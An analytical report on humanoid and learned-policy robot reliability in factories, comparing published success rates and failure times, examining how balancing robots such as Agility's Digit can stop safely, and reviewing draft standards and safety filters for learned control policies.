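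AGIBOT, another Chinese maker, has published more hours and higher success rates for its G2 robot. Humanoid.guide's *AGIBOT scales semi-humanoid robots in electronics lines* calls the G2 "semi-humanoid". The G2 has two arms and a wheeled base, so it avoids the difficulties of walking.

AGIBOT's own release on its first large deployment gives a success rate of over 99%, but the version carried by the newswire AAP gives over 99.9%, which allows a tenth as many failures. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) supports the higher figure, if an "error" there means a failed operation. At the reported 310 products an hour, an eight-hour run covers about 2,500 products. A run with no errors would be practically impossible at a 99% success rate, which would produce about 25 errors, but would have about an 8% chance at 99.9%.

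The same release reports more than 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation, with less than 4% lost to downtime. Four per cent of 140 hours is 5.6 hours, so the robot or its line may have been stopped for more than half a working day. An availability of 96% would be well below 99.41%, the lowest availability of any painting robot in the Malaysian car-plant study, although AGIBOT's downtime may include faults in other equipment.

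Converting the success rates into times makes the records easier to compare:

| Robot and task | Success rate | Cycle time | Average time between failed cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, sheet metal (target only) | 99% | 84 s | 2.3 hours |
| Xiaomi, nut loading, March 2026 | 90.2% | 76 s | 13 minutes |
| Xiaomi, nut loading, July 2026 | 98% | 76 s, if unchanged | 1.1 hours |
| AGIBOT G2, April 2026, company release | 99% | about 20 s | 33 minutes |
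| AGIBOT G2, April 2026, newswire version | 99.9% | about 20 s | 5.6 hours |

A robot with a shorter cycle needs a higher success rate to run as long between failures. If the G2 and Figure 02 both succeeded at 99% of operations, the G2 would fail about four times as often per hour because it attempts four times as many operations.

In June 2026, AGIBOT streamed six days of work from a tablet factory in Nanchang. AGIBOT (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%. At that rate, about six tasks failed, or one every ten hours across all the robots on the line.

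AGIBOT may already have the data to demonstrate a respectable MTBF. According to LeiTech, the company says that eight G2 robots have run continuously on a tablet inspection line for 105 days, again with 99.99% success. If they ran around the clock, they accumulated about 20,000 robot-hours. That would demonstrate an MTBF of about 6,700 hours if there were no hardware failures, which is better than the weakest of the painting robots achieved, but only about 1,200 hours if there were ten. The success rate doesn't show how many hardware failures there were.

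The records for two other well-known humanoids are less detailed. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic carrying boxes) in a warehouse over about a year, according to New Market Pitch. This is evidence of regular work, but calculating an MTBF would also require operating hours and the number of failures. The same page reports that the Chinese maker UBTECH admitted its Walker S2 works at roughly half the efficiency of a person. Low productivity also affects reliability, because a station that needs two robots running to match one worker breaks down twice as often as either robot alone.

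### Figure 03

In May 2026, Figure had its newer robots turn parcels on a conveyor belt so that the barcodes faced down. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots handled 249,560 parcels in 200 hours. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures, although the robots sometimes dropped a parcel or placed one badly.

The robots took turns, because a battery lasts about four hours. Together they averaged one parcel every 2.9 seconds, almost exactly the pace of a single robot in an earlier contest with a human intern, so only one seems to have worked at a time. The 200 hours are therefore the station's working hours, shared among the robots. The zero-failure bound then gives an MTBF of at least about 67 working hours.

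Figure had planned a run of only eight hours. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Adcock as saying the company kept going because the first day had gone well. Extending the run does not distort the bound, since a failure on any later day would have counted against the robots. The bound could still be misleading if Figure had tried similar runs before and did not mention the ones that went badly. Figure streamed this run live, which made it harder to hide a failure once the run had started.

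Dropped parcels may matter more to a warehouse than hardware failures. At this pace, a robot that mishandled one parcel in a thousand would mishandle one every 48 minutes. Someone would then have to pick up the parcel, or the sorting system would have to continue without it.

Figure 03 has also gone to Spartanburg, where it takes unsorted parts from containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. According to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, the parts shift and overlap, so the robot has to adjust its grasp each time, and it must also pull the loaded trolley. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling on the move at BMW Spartanburg* is a first-hand account of the robot at work. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* mentions wireless charging "designed for higher availability". None of the three gives operating hours, a success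 rate or a failure count. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, said in August 2026 that the robots were still slower than people.

### Why a humanoid has more to go wrong

A typical industrial arm has six joints. Suppose a humanoid has 40, including those in its hands. By the series rule, joints reliable enough to give the arm an MTBF of 100,000 hours would give the humanoid only 15,000, not counting failures of its computers, cameras or battery. If a maker tests single joints and finds an MTBF of 10,000 hours, the whole robot will have a joint failure about every 250 hours.

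A humanoid's joints are unlikely to match the quality of a conventional arm's, because its motors and gears have to fit inside a limb. Figure AI blames the trouble with Figure 02's forearm on tight packaging, heat and the need for three directions of movement. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer. This removes the board and the cables that moved with the wrist, so they no longer add to the robot's overall failure rate. Cables that bend with a joint also wear out in conventional arms, but a humanoid has many more joints for them to cross.

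A humanoid's hands put small moving parts where the robot touches sharp metal. A welding arm has a simpler tool, which a technician can unbolt and replace.

A fixed arm draws its power from the building, but a humanoid whose battery lasts four hours needs at least two battery changes or recharges in a 10-hour shift. Each one can fail because of a bad connection or a missed docking. The G2 has two batteries that staff can replace while it runs, which reduces lost time but adds connectors.

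Legs have to work even when the robot is only reaching for a part. Figure 02 took an estimated 1.2 million steps at BMW, about 40 per cycle. If one step in a million had caused a fall, the robot would have fallen about once during the deployment. A fall can also damage components that were working, which violates the series rule's assumption that failures are independent. Some manufacturers avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. BMW's pilot in Leipzig uses AEON, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid. Carscoops reports that Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are".

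### Humanoids compared with fixed arms

Makers usually claim an MTBF of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for a fixed arm, while the painting robots' MTBF was about 5,300 to 20,900 hours. To show that Figure 02 matched the least reliable painting robot, Figure would have needed nearly 16,000 hours without a failure, about 13 times the total hours of the BMW deployment. Showing an MTBF of 40,000 hours would take 120,000 hours without a failure.

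The published evidence therefore does not show that humanoids are as reliable as arms. Their design gives good reason to expect that they are less reliable, but the evidence does not establish by how much. A humanoid with an MTBF of 417 hours would break down as often as 96 arms combined, each with an MTBF of 40,000 hours, but 417 hours is the highest MTBF that the BMW record could have demonstrated, even with no failures.

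The comparison also puts humanoids at a disadvantage because an arm's MTBF normally covers the arm alone, while other equipment brings each part to a fixed position. A humanoid finds the part and carries it to the fixture, so its success rate includes errors that would count as feeder or clamp faults in a conventional cell. In the South African welding cell, a stuck robot accounted for only about a ninth of the recorded faults. A fairer comparison for a buyer would be between the humanoid and the arm with all the equipment the arm needs.

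Even on that basis, simpler automation may be the better choice. In *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, Kulkarni (2026) names reliability as one of the obstacles to general-purpose robots and argues that specialised machines already work dependably. Carscoops quotes Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, as saying that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

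### Whether a person can cover the stoppages

Humanoids may not need to be as reliable as robot arms if a worker can take over when a humanoid stops. People already load sheet metal at stations built for them. But when a welding arm breaks down, nobody can do its work by hand while a technician repairs it.

In the line of 200 robots described earlier, each robot needed an MTBF of 19,000 hours for every hour that each failure stopped the line. If a worker could replace a failed humanoid on that line within three minutes, the humanoid would need an MTBF of only 950 hours. A maker could demonstrate that with about 2,850 hours of operation without a failure, a little over twice the runtime at BMW.

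This argument works for breakdowns but much less well for failed cycles, which are far more frequent. The same line makes 342,000 car bodies a year. A humanoid that loaded parts for each of them with 99% success would fail 3,420 times. If each failure delayed the line by ten seconds, the line would lose 9.5 hours a year, while the robot's share of the permitted downtime is 18 minutes. A stock of finished parts after the loading station could absorb short delays, but humanoids are better suited to work that does not directly control the pace of the line, such as filling trolleys.

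Someone also has to be available to fix failed cycles. Suppose one attendant looks after ten humanoids on 84-second cycles, and each failure takes two minutes to fix. At 99% success, the attendant would spend nearly an hour and a half of a 10-hour shift fixing about 43 failures. At 98%, the work would take almost three hours. At 90%, the rate for Xiaomi's newer tasks, it would take more than 14 hours, too much for one attendant.

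The cost of supervision depends on how many robots each person can cover. New Market Pitch puts the rent for a Digit at $10 to $25 an hour and the entry-level US factory wage at around $20. At that wage, one attendant for ten robots adds about $2 an hour to the cost of each, while one attendant per robot adds as much as the worker the robot was supposed to replace. As of April 2026, according to the same page, every humanoid working in a factory still had a human supervisor on site.

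Relying on people to deal with stoppages also exposes them to the robot more often. At a 99% success rate, the attendant would have to come within reach of the ten humanoids more than 10,000 times in a year of 250 shifts. The attendant needs the robot to stay still on each visit, but a two-legged humanoid may have to keep moving to stay upright.

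## Agility's Digit: making a balancing robot stop safely

Cutting the power makes most fixed arms safe because brakes lock their joints and their bases are bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power can drop it on the person who pressed the stop button. Locking the joints does not solve the problem. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering society IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that designers must assume a humanoid with locked joints is unstable.

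Agility Robotics has dealt with this problem for longer than most makers, because Amazon began using its robot Digit in 2023. The company has redesigned Digit's stopping method several times, and the robot still operates behind barriers.

### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | Power | Fixed arm | Balancing robot |
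|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes lock the arm in place | Falls, unless its posture is already stable |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows down, then locks | Can take a step, kneel or sit before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on after the stop | Holds still under monitoring | Can stand still, but only by continuing to balance |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the machine's power off. A humanoid that stands still with its motors powered has made only a category 2 stop. To complete a category 1 stop, it must reach a posture that it can hold without power.

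A walking robot may also need another step before it can stand still. In the simplest model of walking, it can come to rest only if its foot supports it at a point ahead of its centre of mass by the distance

d = v × √(z/g),

where v is its speed, z is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Roboticists call this the capture point. For a robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the distance is 0.30 m. If its standing foot reaches only 0.12 m ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can stop without another step only at speeds below about 0.4 m/s. At 1 m/s, a category 0 stop would remove the power it needs for that step.

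### The energy of a fall

According to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report, the next model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is at half its height and falls to the floor, the energy released is

E = m × g × h/2 = 129 × 9.81 × 0.905 ≈ 1,150 joules.

A 10 kg weight would have to fall almost 12 metres to release as much energy. The true height is slightly lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still a little above the floor.

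The table applies the same formula to an early Digit (New Equipment Digest, *Digit*), Atlas (figures from its maker, Boston Dynamics, 2026), and the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's report.

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Digit | 45 kg | 1.58 m | 350 J |
| Average humanoid, 2025 | 66 kg | 1.63 m | 530 J |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 1.90 m | 840 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.81 m | 1,150 J |

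The contact limits for collaborative arms allow far less energy. For a chest that is free to move, the limit of 280 newtons and the stiffness of 25 N/mm correspond to about 1.6 joules. The floor and the robot's own structure would absorb most of the energy of a fall, but if 1% of the energy of Digit 5's fall went into someone's chest, it would be seven times the 1.6-joule limit.

A robot with locked joints topples like a pole. Digit 5 would take about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor from a lean of five degrees, and its head would land at about 7 m/s. Someone watching might step clear in that time, but someone crouching with their back to the robot probably would not. If the knees fold instead, the robot lands closer to its feet. A falling load would add as much as 490 joules of impact energy if Digit 5 dropped the most it can carry, 22.7 kg, from its maximum working height of 2.2 m.

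### How Digit's stop has changed

Agility Robotics reports in *Built for the Real World* that, up to the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop, which worked only if a person noticed the danger and pressed the button.

Agility then added an external safety controller that communicated with the robot, but Digit fell if the connection failed. Safety engineers normally design a machine to stop when it loses a signal, so that a broken wire can't leave it running. Stopping this way is safe for a fixed arm, like the burnt-out relay coil failure described earlier, but it could make Digit fall and injure someone nearby.

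The next version, which Agility Robotics presented at a trade fair in 2025, had an onboard safety controller, a small industrial computer separate from the main one that could intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Agility also added a hand-held control for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, which now brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d, the usual level for a robot arm's protective stop.

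PL d gives less assurance for Digit than for a robot arm, because Digit has to keep balancing while it stops. Agility does not say in its account which computer does the balancing. If the main computer does, a bug that triggers a stop could also make the robot fall. If the safety controller does, its software must be far more complex than the logic that cuts power to an arm.

Prather and Keller argue that a rate of failures per hour suits electronic components but is a poor measure of balance. Whether a robot recovers depends on its posture, the floor and the disturbance, and it may fall even when nothing has broken. If Digit made one category 1 stop an hour and stayed upright in 99.9% of those stops, it would fall about once every 1,000 hours, while PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To meet that limit, it would have to fall in fewer than one in a million stops.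 Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three million stops without a fall.

Agility acknowledges that the onboard controller and the category 1 stop were not enough to guarantee people's safety. Every Digit at a customer's site therefore works inside a cell with physical barriers.

### What the test laboratory approved

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories as competent to test products. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* announces that Digit received approval from one of these laboratories on a customer's production line. The audit included on-site checks for mechanical, shock (presumably electric) and interaction hazards. Agility presents compliance with safety standards as a way to satisfy the "General Duty Clause", the US legal requirement that employers keep workplaces free of recognised serious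 hazards.

The approval applies to a working installation. Every deployed Digit has barriers around it, so the laboratory presumably assessed the robot and its cell together. The approval is useful evidence that this arrangement protects workers, but it doesn't show that Digit could work safely without the cell.

Agility also lists six standards it built Digit to meet, including ISO 12100, ISO 13849 and ISO 10218. The list includes R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, which is the only one Prather and Keller found that does not exclude balancing robots. R15.08 requires stable operation during travel, but the only tipping risk it covers is from a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A robot could therefore meet the standard without any test of what happens when it stumbles.

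### Digit 5 and work without barriers

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced the new model on 15 September. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that people and the robot can share a space without barriers as long as they keep a safe distance. Agility does not intend them to make physical contact. Prather and Keller say that nobody yet knows what contact limits would suit a humanoid.

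The robot detects people with a learned system that runs on NVIDIA's Halos safety platform. It can stop or sit down when someone comes near (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026), and it signals with lights and sounds before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

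Kneeling makes a fall less dangerous, but it takes time. Suppose the robot is walking towards a person at 1 m/s. It reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes another second and half a metre to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, and the robot covers 0.60 m. Prather and Keller suggest, only as an illustration, a fall zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, which adds 1.81 m. The required separation is then 4.17 m, before allowing for measurement errors. If the robot also takes a second to kneel and must finish before the person enters the fall zone, the separation rises to 5.77 m.

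The robot may not see a person around a corner until they are much closer than that. Sensors mounted elsewhere in the building could help. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that use more than the robot's own sensors, and on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot.

Removing the barriers may save less space than it seems. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't have 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, each cell takes up about 19 m². A circle with a radius of 4.17 m covers 55 m², and one with a radius of 5.77 m covers 105 m². People could walk through these circles, unlike a cell, but the robot would have to stop and kneel each time. If someone passed every five minutes and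 each pause lasted 15 seconds, the robot would lose 5% of its working time, and in a busy aisle it might lose most of the day.

The launch dates have moved. In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* then reported that early units would reach customers in December, with wider deployment after the company had gathered safety data. At the September launch, according to 凤凰网, Agility expected to open early access in the first half of 2027 and start commercial sales at the end of that year. The December units may be trial machines that come before early access. Barrier-free work by Digit 5 is still only planned, and no operating record has been published.

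### The gap in standards and ISO 25785-1

In its notice of a proposed new international standard, MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, explained that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility and that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and does not apply to industrial workplaces. A maker can borrow from all three standards, but none specifies how a robot that might fall should stop.

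The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. The standard is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It excludes robots that a person drives by remote control, rides or wears, as well as the hazards of freezers and of loads such as molten metal.

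By June 2026, the document was a committee draft (stage 30.20), open for comment by members of the ISO committee. A wider vote and final approval still had to follow. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That points to publication in mid-2028, about six months after Digit 5 is due to go on sale. Agility's first customers for barrier-free robots would therefore have to rely on the company's risk assessment and their own.

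Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for installed applications, which would cover matters such as aisle layout. The European version has been in preparation since January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Agility is also helping to write a US technical report on the same robots, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108. Its involvement is valuable because it has more experience with balancing robots in factories than almost anyone, but it also has a commercial interest in rules its own design can meet.

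### What counts as a safe state

The working group has to decide how much to prescribe. According to Novanta, the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, because strict rules could soon be out of date. Prather and Keller want more detail. They complain that existing robot standards often require only enough stability, or performance "fit for the safety goal", without giving manufacturers a figure to meet.

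They offer a scale of possible responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb energy |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

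A higher level reduces the danger from a fall but relies on more of the robot still working. Level 0 relies on almost nothing still working, which is a strong argument for it when the fault is in the software. It is also the better response if the robot has trapped someone's hand in a folding joint, since curling up could crush the hand. Level 3 needs working sensors, planning and balance when something has already gone wrong. One variant keeps enough power in reserve to move the joints after the main supply fails. At Level 4, the robot could lean so that it would fall away from a person if it collapsed, but it can't lean away from two people on opposite sides.

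Many safety standards also require that a stop create no new hazards. A humanoid may have to swing an arm or step backwards to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller conclude that designers can reduce the risk from instability but can't eliminate the hazard. A workable standard would therefore have to accept some chance of a fall and limit it. It could also allow different responses, such as a controlled sit when a person approaches and an immediate power cut when someone is trapped.

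### The stability measures still missing

To set such a limit, the working group needs a way to measure stability. Prather and Keller found no published standard test for humanoids and no consistent definition of stability across standards. Researchers have several measures, including the capture point, the angle of sway and the margin of stability, but most describe the robot only at a given instant. A safety system needs to predict whether the robot will still be stable after its next movement.

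Some controllers calculate in advance where the robot could step to recover its balance, and allow only movements that keep such a place within reach. This gives a yes-or-no answer but does not show how large a push the robot could withstand, so a buyer can't use it to compare two robots or set a minimum.

The study group proposes six kinds of test: standing still while someone pushes or pulls the robot, walking over different surfaces, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and physically interacting with a person. Testers would record results such as the largest push the robot survived, the number of falls and the force of impact. But a humanoid can face far more combinations of tasks, floors and disturbances than anyone can test. Prather and Keller say nobody has proved that a robot that does well in set tests will also do well in real work, so they recommend continuing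 to monitor stability once the robot is in service.

### Alternatives to a standing robot

A wheeled base avoids most of the problem. If the base is wide and heavy enough, the robot stays upright with the power off, so an ordinary category 0 stop works. The robot can still tip if it lifts a heavy load too high or brakes hard on a slope, but engineers have long calculated these risks for industrial trucks. Legs let a robot climb steps and reach high shelves from a narrow footprint, but they add little where the floor is flat and the aisles are wide, and they make the safety problem harder. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels.

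Reducing the robot's mass makes a fall less dangerous, but not harmless. In a fall, the early Digit would release less than a third of Digit 5's energy, but still more than 200 times the contact limit for the chest. Agility has also made the robot heavier. Digit 5 weighs nearly three times as much as the early model but can lift only about a quarter more. Prather and Keller mention airbags, soft contact points and a low centre of gravity, which could make an injury less severe but would not prevent the fall.

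Sitting or kneeling works best when the robot has plenty of time, which barriers can provide. A gate could stay locked until the robot has sat down and its power is off, so that an attendant who comes to pick up a dropped part never encounters a standing robot. This arrangement does not depend on recognising people or predicting how fast they walk, but it takes up floor space and rules out tasks that people and the robot do side by side. Until someone can show how often a humanoid falls when it stops, barriers are the safer choice for a robot that needs legs.

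## Learned control policies behind a conventional safety system

A learned controller, which roboticists call a policy, is software trained on data to choose a robot's movements instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Because a policy has no written rules to review, it does not fit the development process that ISO 13849-1 requires for safety software.

Designers usually give the learned policy no safety function. A separate safety system built from conventional parts limits the robot's speed, force and workspace, and can stop the robot whatever the policy commands. The performance level then applies only to the safety system. Humanoid makers are adopting the same arrangement. The Italian company Generative Bionics combines AI with independent safety-critical control in a humanoid that it plans to test in a shipyard in early 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview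 with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

A learned policy has a safety function if it also keeps a humanoid upright, because a controlled stop then depends on it. In that case, the policy is no longer separate from the safety system.

### From camera image to motor

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a policy from the American company Physical Intelligence. They ran it on several robots, including a pair of UR5e arms, the model in the earlier protective-stop example. A movement of one of these arms starts with a picture and goes through five steps:

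1. A front camera and a camera on each wrist take pictures, and the arms report their joint positions.
2. The policy, a neural network with about 5 billion parameters, combines this information with a written instruction.
3. The network produces a "chunk" of 50 future positions for the joints.
4. The arm carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a new chunk based on a later picture.
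5. A simple conventional controller compares each target position with the actual one and drives the motors to close the gap.

In a factory, the safety system would act on the result of the last step. It would measure the joints' positions and speeds itself and stop the arm if any exceeded the limits set by the integrator. A light curtain would connect directly to the safety system. Neither the joint measurements nor the light curtain's signal passes through the policy, so the UR5e's PFH of 1.20 × 10⁻⁷ for a safeguard stop is the same whether a policy or an ordinary program moves the arm.

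The policy would react too slowly to protect anyone. The robots take 25 steps based on each camera image, which lasts half a second for most of them, at 50 steps a second. The policy's training also allows for up to 240 milliseconds of calculation, so a robot may be acting on an image that is 0.74 seconds old. A person can walk 1.2 m in that time. The UR5e arms take only 20 steps a second, which raises the delay to about 1.5 seconds.

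Physical Intelligence reports in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that most of its early customers' applications used a control policy hosted in the cloud, and that some had trouble with network connections. The safety system has to be on site. The integrator must also decide what the arm does when the connection fails and commands stop arriving, particularly if the arm is holding something.

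### A safety filter in its simplest form

A protective stop interrupts the work. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a dangerous command only as much as necessary. Suppose that d is the distance from the robot to a person and d₀ is the minimum distance allowed. The filter applies the rule

approach speed ≤ a × (d − d₀).

With a = 2 per second and a margin d − d₀ of 0.3 m, the speed limit is 0.6 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. With a margin of 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s. If the robot always approaches at the limit, a fraction e^(−at) of its initial margin remains after t seconds. Starting from 0.3 m, it has 4 cm left after one second, and in theory it never reaches d₀. The margin is a simple example of a control barrier function.

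The rule depends on the sensors measuring d correctly. If they overestimate it by 10 cm, the robot can come 10 cm closer than the minimum.

It also assumes that the robot can brake in time. To follow the limit, the robot must decelerate at *a* times its speed, or 1.2 m/s² at 0.6 m/s. The arm in the earlier separation example brakes from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds, which is 2.5 m/s², so it could follow this rule at speeds up to 1.25 m/s. A larger value of *a* lets the robot work faster near people but requires harder braking.

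If the person is moving too, the limit applies to how fast the gap closes. When someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s with 0.3 m to spare, the robot has to retreat at 1 m/s, and it may not have room to do so. A robot with a filter therefore still needs a separation distance and a stop.

### Experiments with filters on learned policies

A real arm has to keep every part of itself, and whatever it holds, away from every obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does this for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy. The filter uses sensor data to calculate a value for every point in the workspace, which is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. It replaces d − d₀ in the simple rule with this value and applies the rule at several hundred points on the arm and the held object.

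The calculation has to be fast. Mapping a workspace 2.4 m across at 1 cm resolution took 262 milliseconds per update. Wilkinson and colleagues cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by using a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace and a 1 cm grid only around the task.

They tested the filter in 1,600 simulated attempts at tasks on cluttered tables:

| Method | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
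|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, protecting only the end of the arm | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| New filter | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

With the new filter, the robot had a third as many collisions as with the earlier one but completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks, it reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Failures often occurred when the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then moved the arm toward an object that the filter kept it from touching.

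Even with the new filter, the arm hit something in about one attempt in 11. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors didn't detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. The arm hit objects on a crowded table, not people, so the result isn't an injury rate, but it shows that the filter is far less dependable than a safety function must be.

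The team also tried the filter on a real Franka arm. They trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, all on a clear table. On a cluttered table, the policy alone completed the task but hit several objects, and with the filter it hit none. In another trial, the arm moved the banana twice without a collision while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The policy ran at 10 Hz and the filter at 150 Hz. These trials show that the method works on real hardware, but there were too few to establish a failure rate.

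Filters must also distinguish the objects the robot is supposed to touch from obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the banana and the bowl from the obstacle map by clearing a box around each, so a hand reaching for the same banana could disappear from the map as well. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that identifies the target from the policy's attention weights, which indicate which parts of the image the policy is using. This is convenient, but it makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to check. If the policy mistook a hand for its target, the filter would no longer treat the hand as an obstacle.

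Some researchers train the filter itself. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that learned filters reduced collisions in 50 test scenes per task. But collision rates remained high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping, when the filters had to work from camera images instead of being given the obstacles' positions.

A performance level requires a limit on how often a camera, graphics card or program fails dangerously, and a guarantee about geometry does not provide one. For now, a filter is best used to reduce collisions and unnecessary stops, with the conventional safety system still behind it.

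### Long runs and success rates

Learned policies have become much more reliable since 2025. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) improved a Physical Intelligence policy by training it on the results of its own attempts (reinforcement learning) and on corrections from human operators. The improved policy made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks, and the extra training roughly halved its failures on the hardest ones.

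A 13-hour run can include mistakes. The test allowed 200 seconds for each drink, and dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) counted as a failure. At that pace, 13 hours is enough for 234 drinks, and about 23 of them would fail at a 90% success rate.

The American start-up Generalist reported higher success rates in April 2026. Its GEN-1 model averaged 99% on a set of simple tasks. In separate runs without intervention, it packed more than 1,800 blocks, folded more than 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts. At a 99% success rate, the chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure would be 13%, and the chance of packing 1,800 blocks without one would be almost zero. Either the model succeeds at block packing far more than 99% of the time or it corrects most of its own mistakes. Generalist says that not every task it has tried reaches 99%, and that some uses would need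 a higher rate.

Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for the project, advertises this performance as "backed by" a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100,000 hours. That figure describes the arm, but most stoppages will come from the policy. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at a 99% success rate it would fail about once every 20 minutes of continuous folding. The arm's claimed MTBF is about 300,000 times as long.

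Success rates usually come from single attempts, after which a person puts everything back in place. On a production line, each cycle starts from wherever the last one ended, and small errors accumulate. *Habilis-β* (2026) therefore measures how long a policy can run before someone has to help. In one-hour runs of a logistics task on a humanoid, the results were as follows:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Success rate | Interventions | Mean time between interventions |
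|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 82.7% | 26 | 137 seconds |
| π0.5 | 19 | 19.6% | 78 | 46 seconds |

The number of interventions matches the number of failed attempts, so neither policy recovered from a failure without help. Tommoro Robotics, which made Habilis-β, ran the comparison itself and chose a competing policy that Physical Intelligence has since replaced. Even the better policy needed help every two and a quarter minutes, which would keep an attendant close to the robot for most of a shift.

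### When the surroundings change

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, so it fails at least twice as often. It had no training data for folding laundry with UR5e arms, but folded shirts successfully with them 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely, also for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

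Figure AI tested its Helix 2.5 policy on household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the policy completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. A new home changes the objects, layout and lighting at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failures. A plant can learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by running the same parts in morning sun and under lamps at night.

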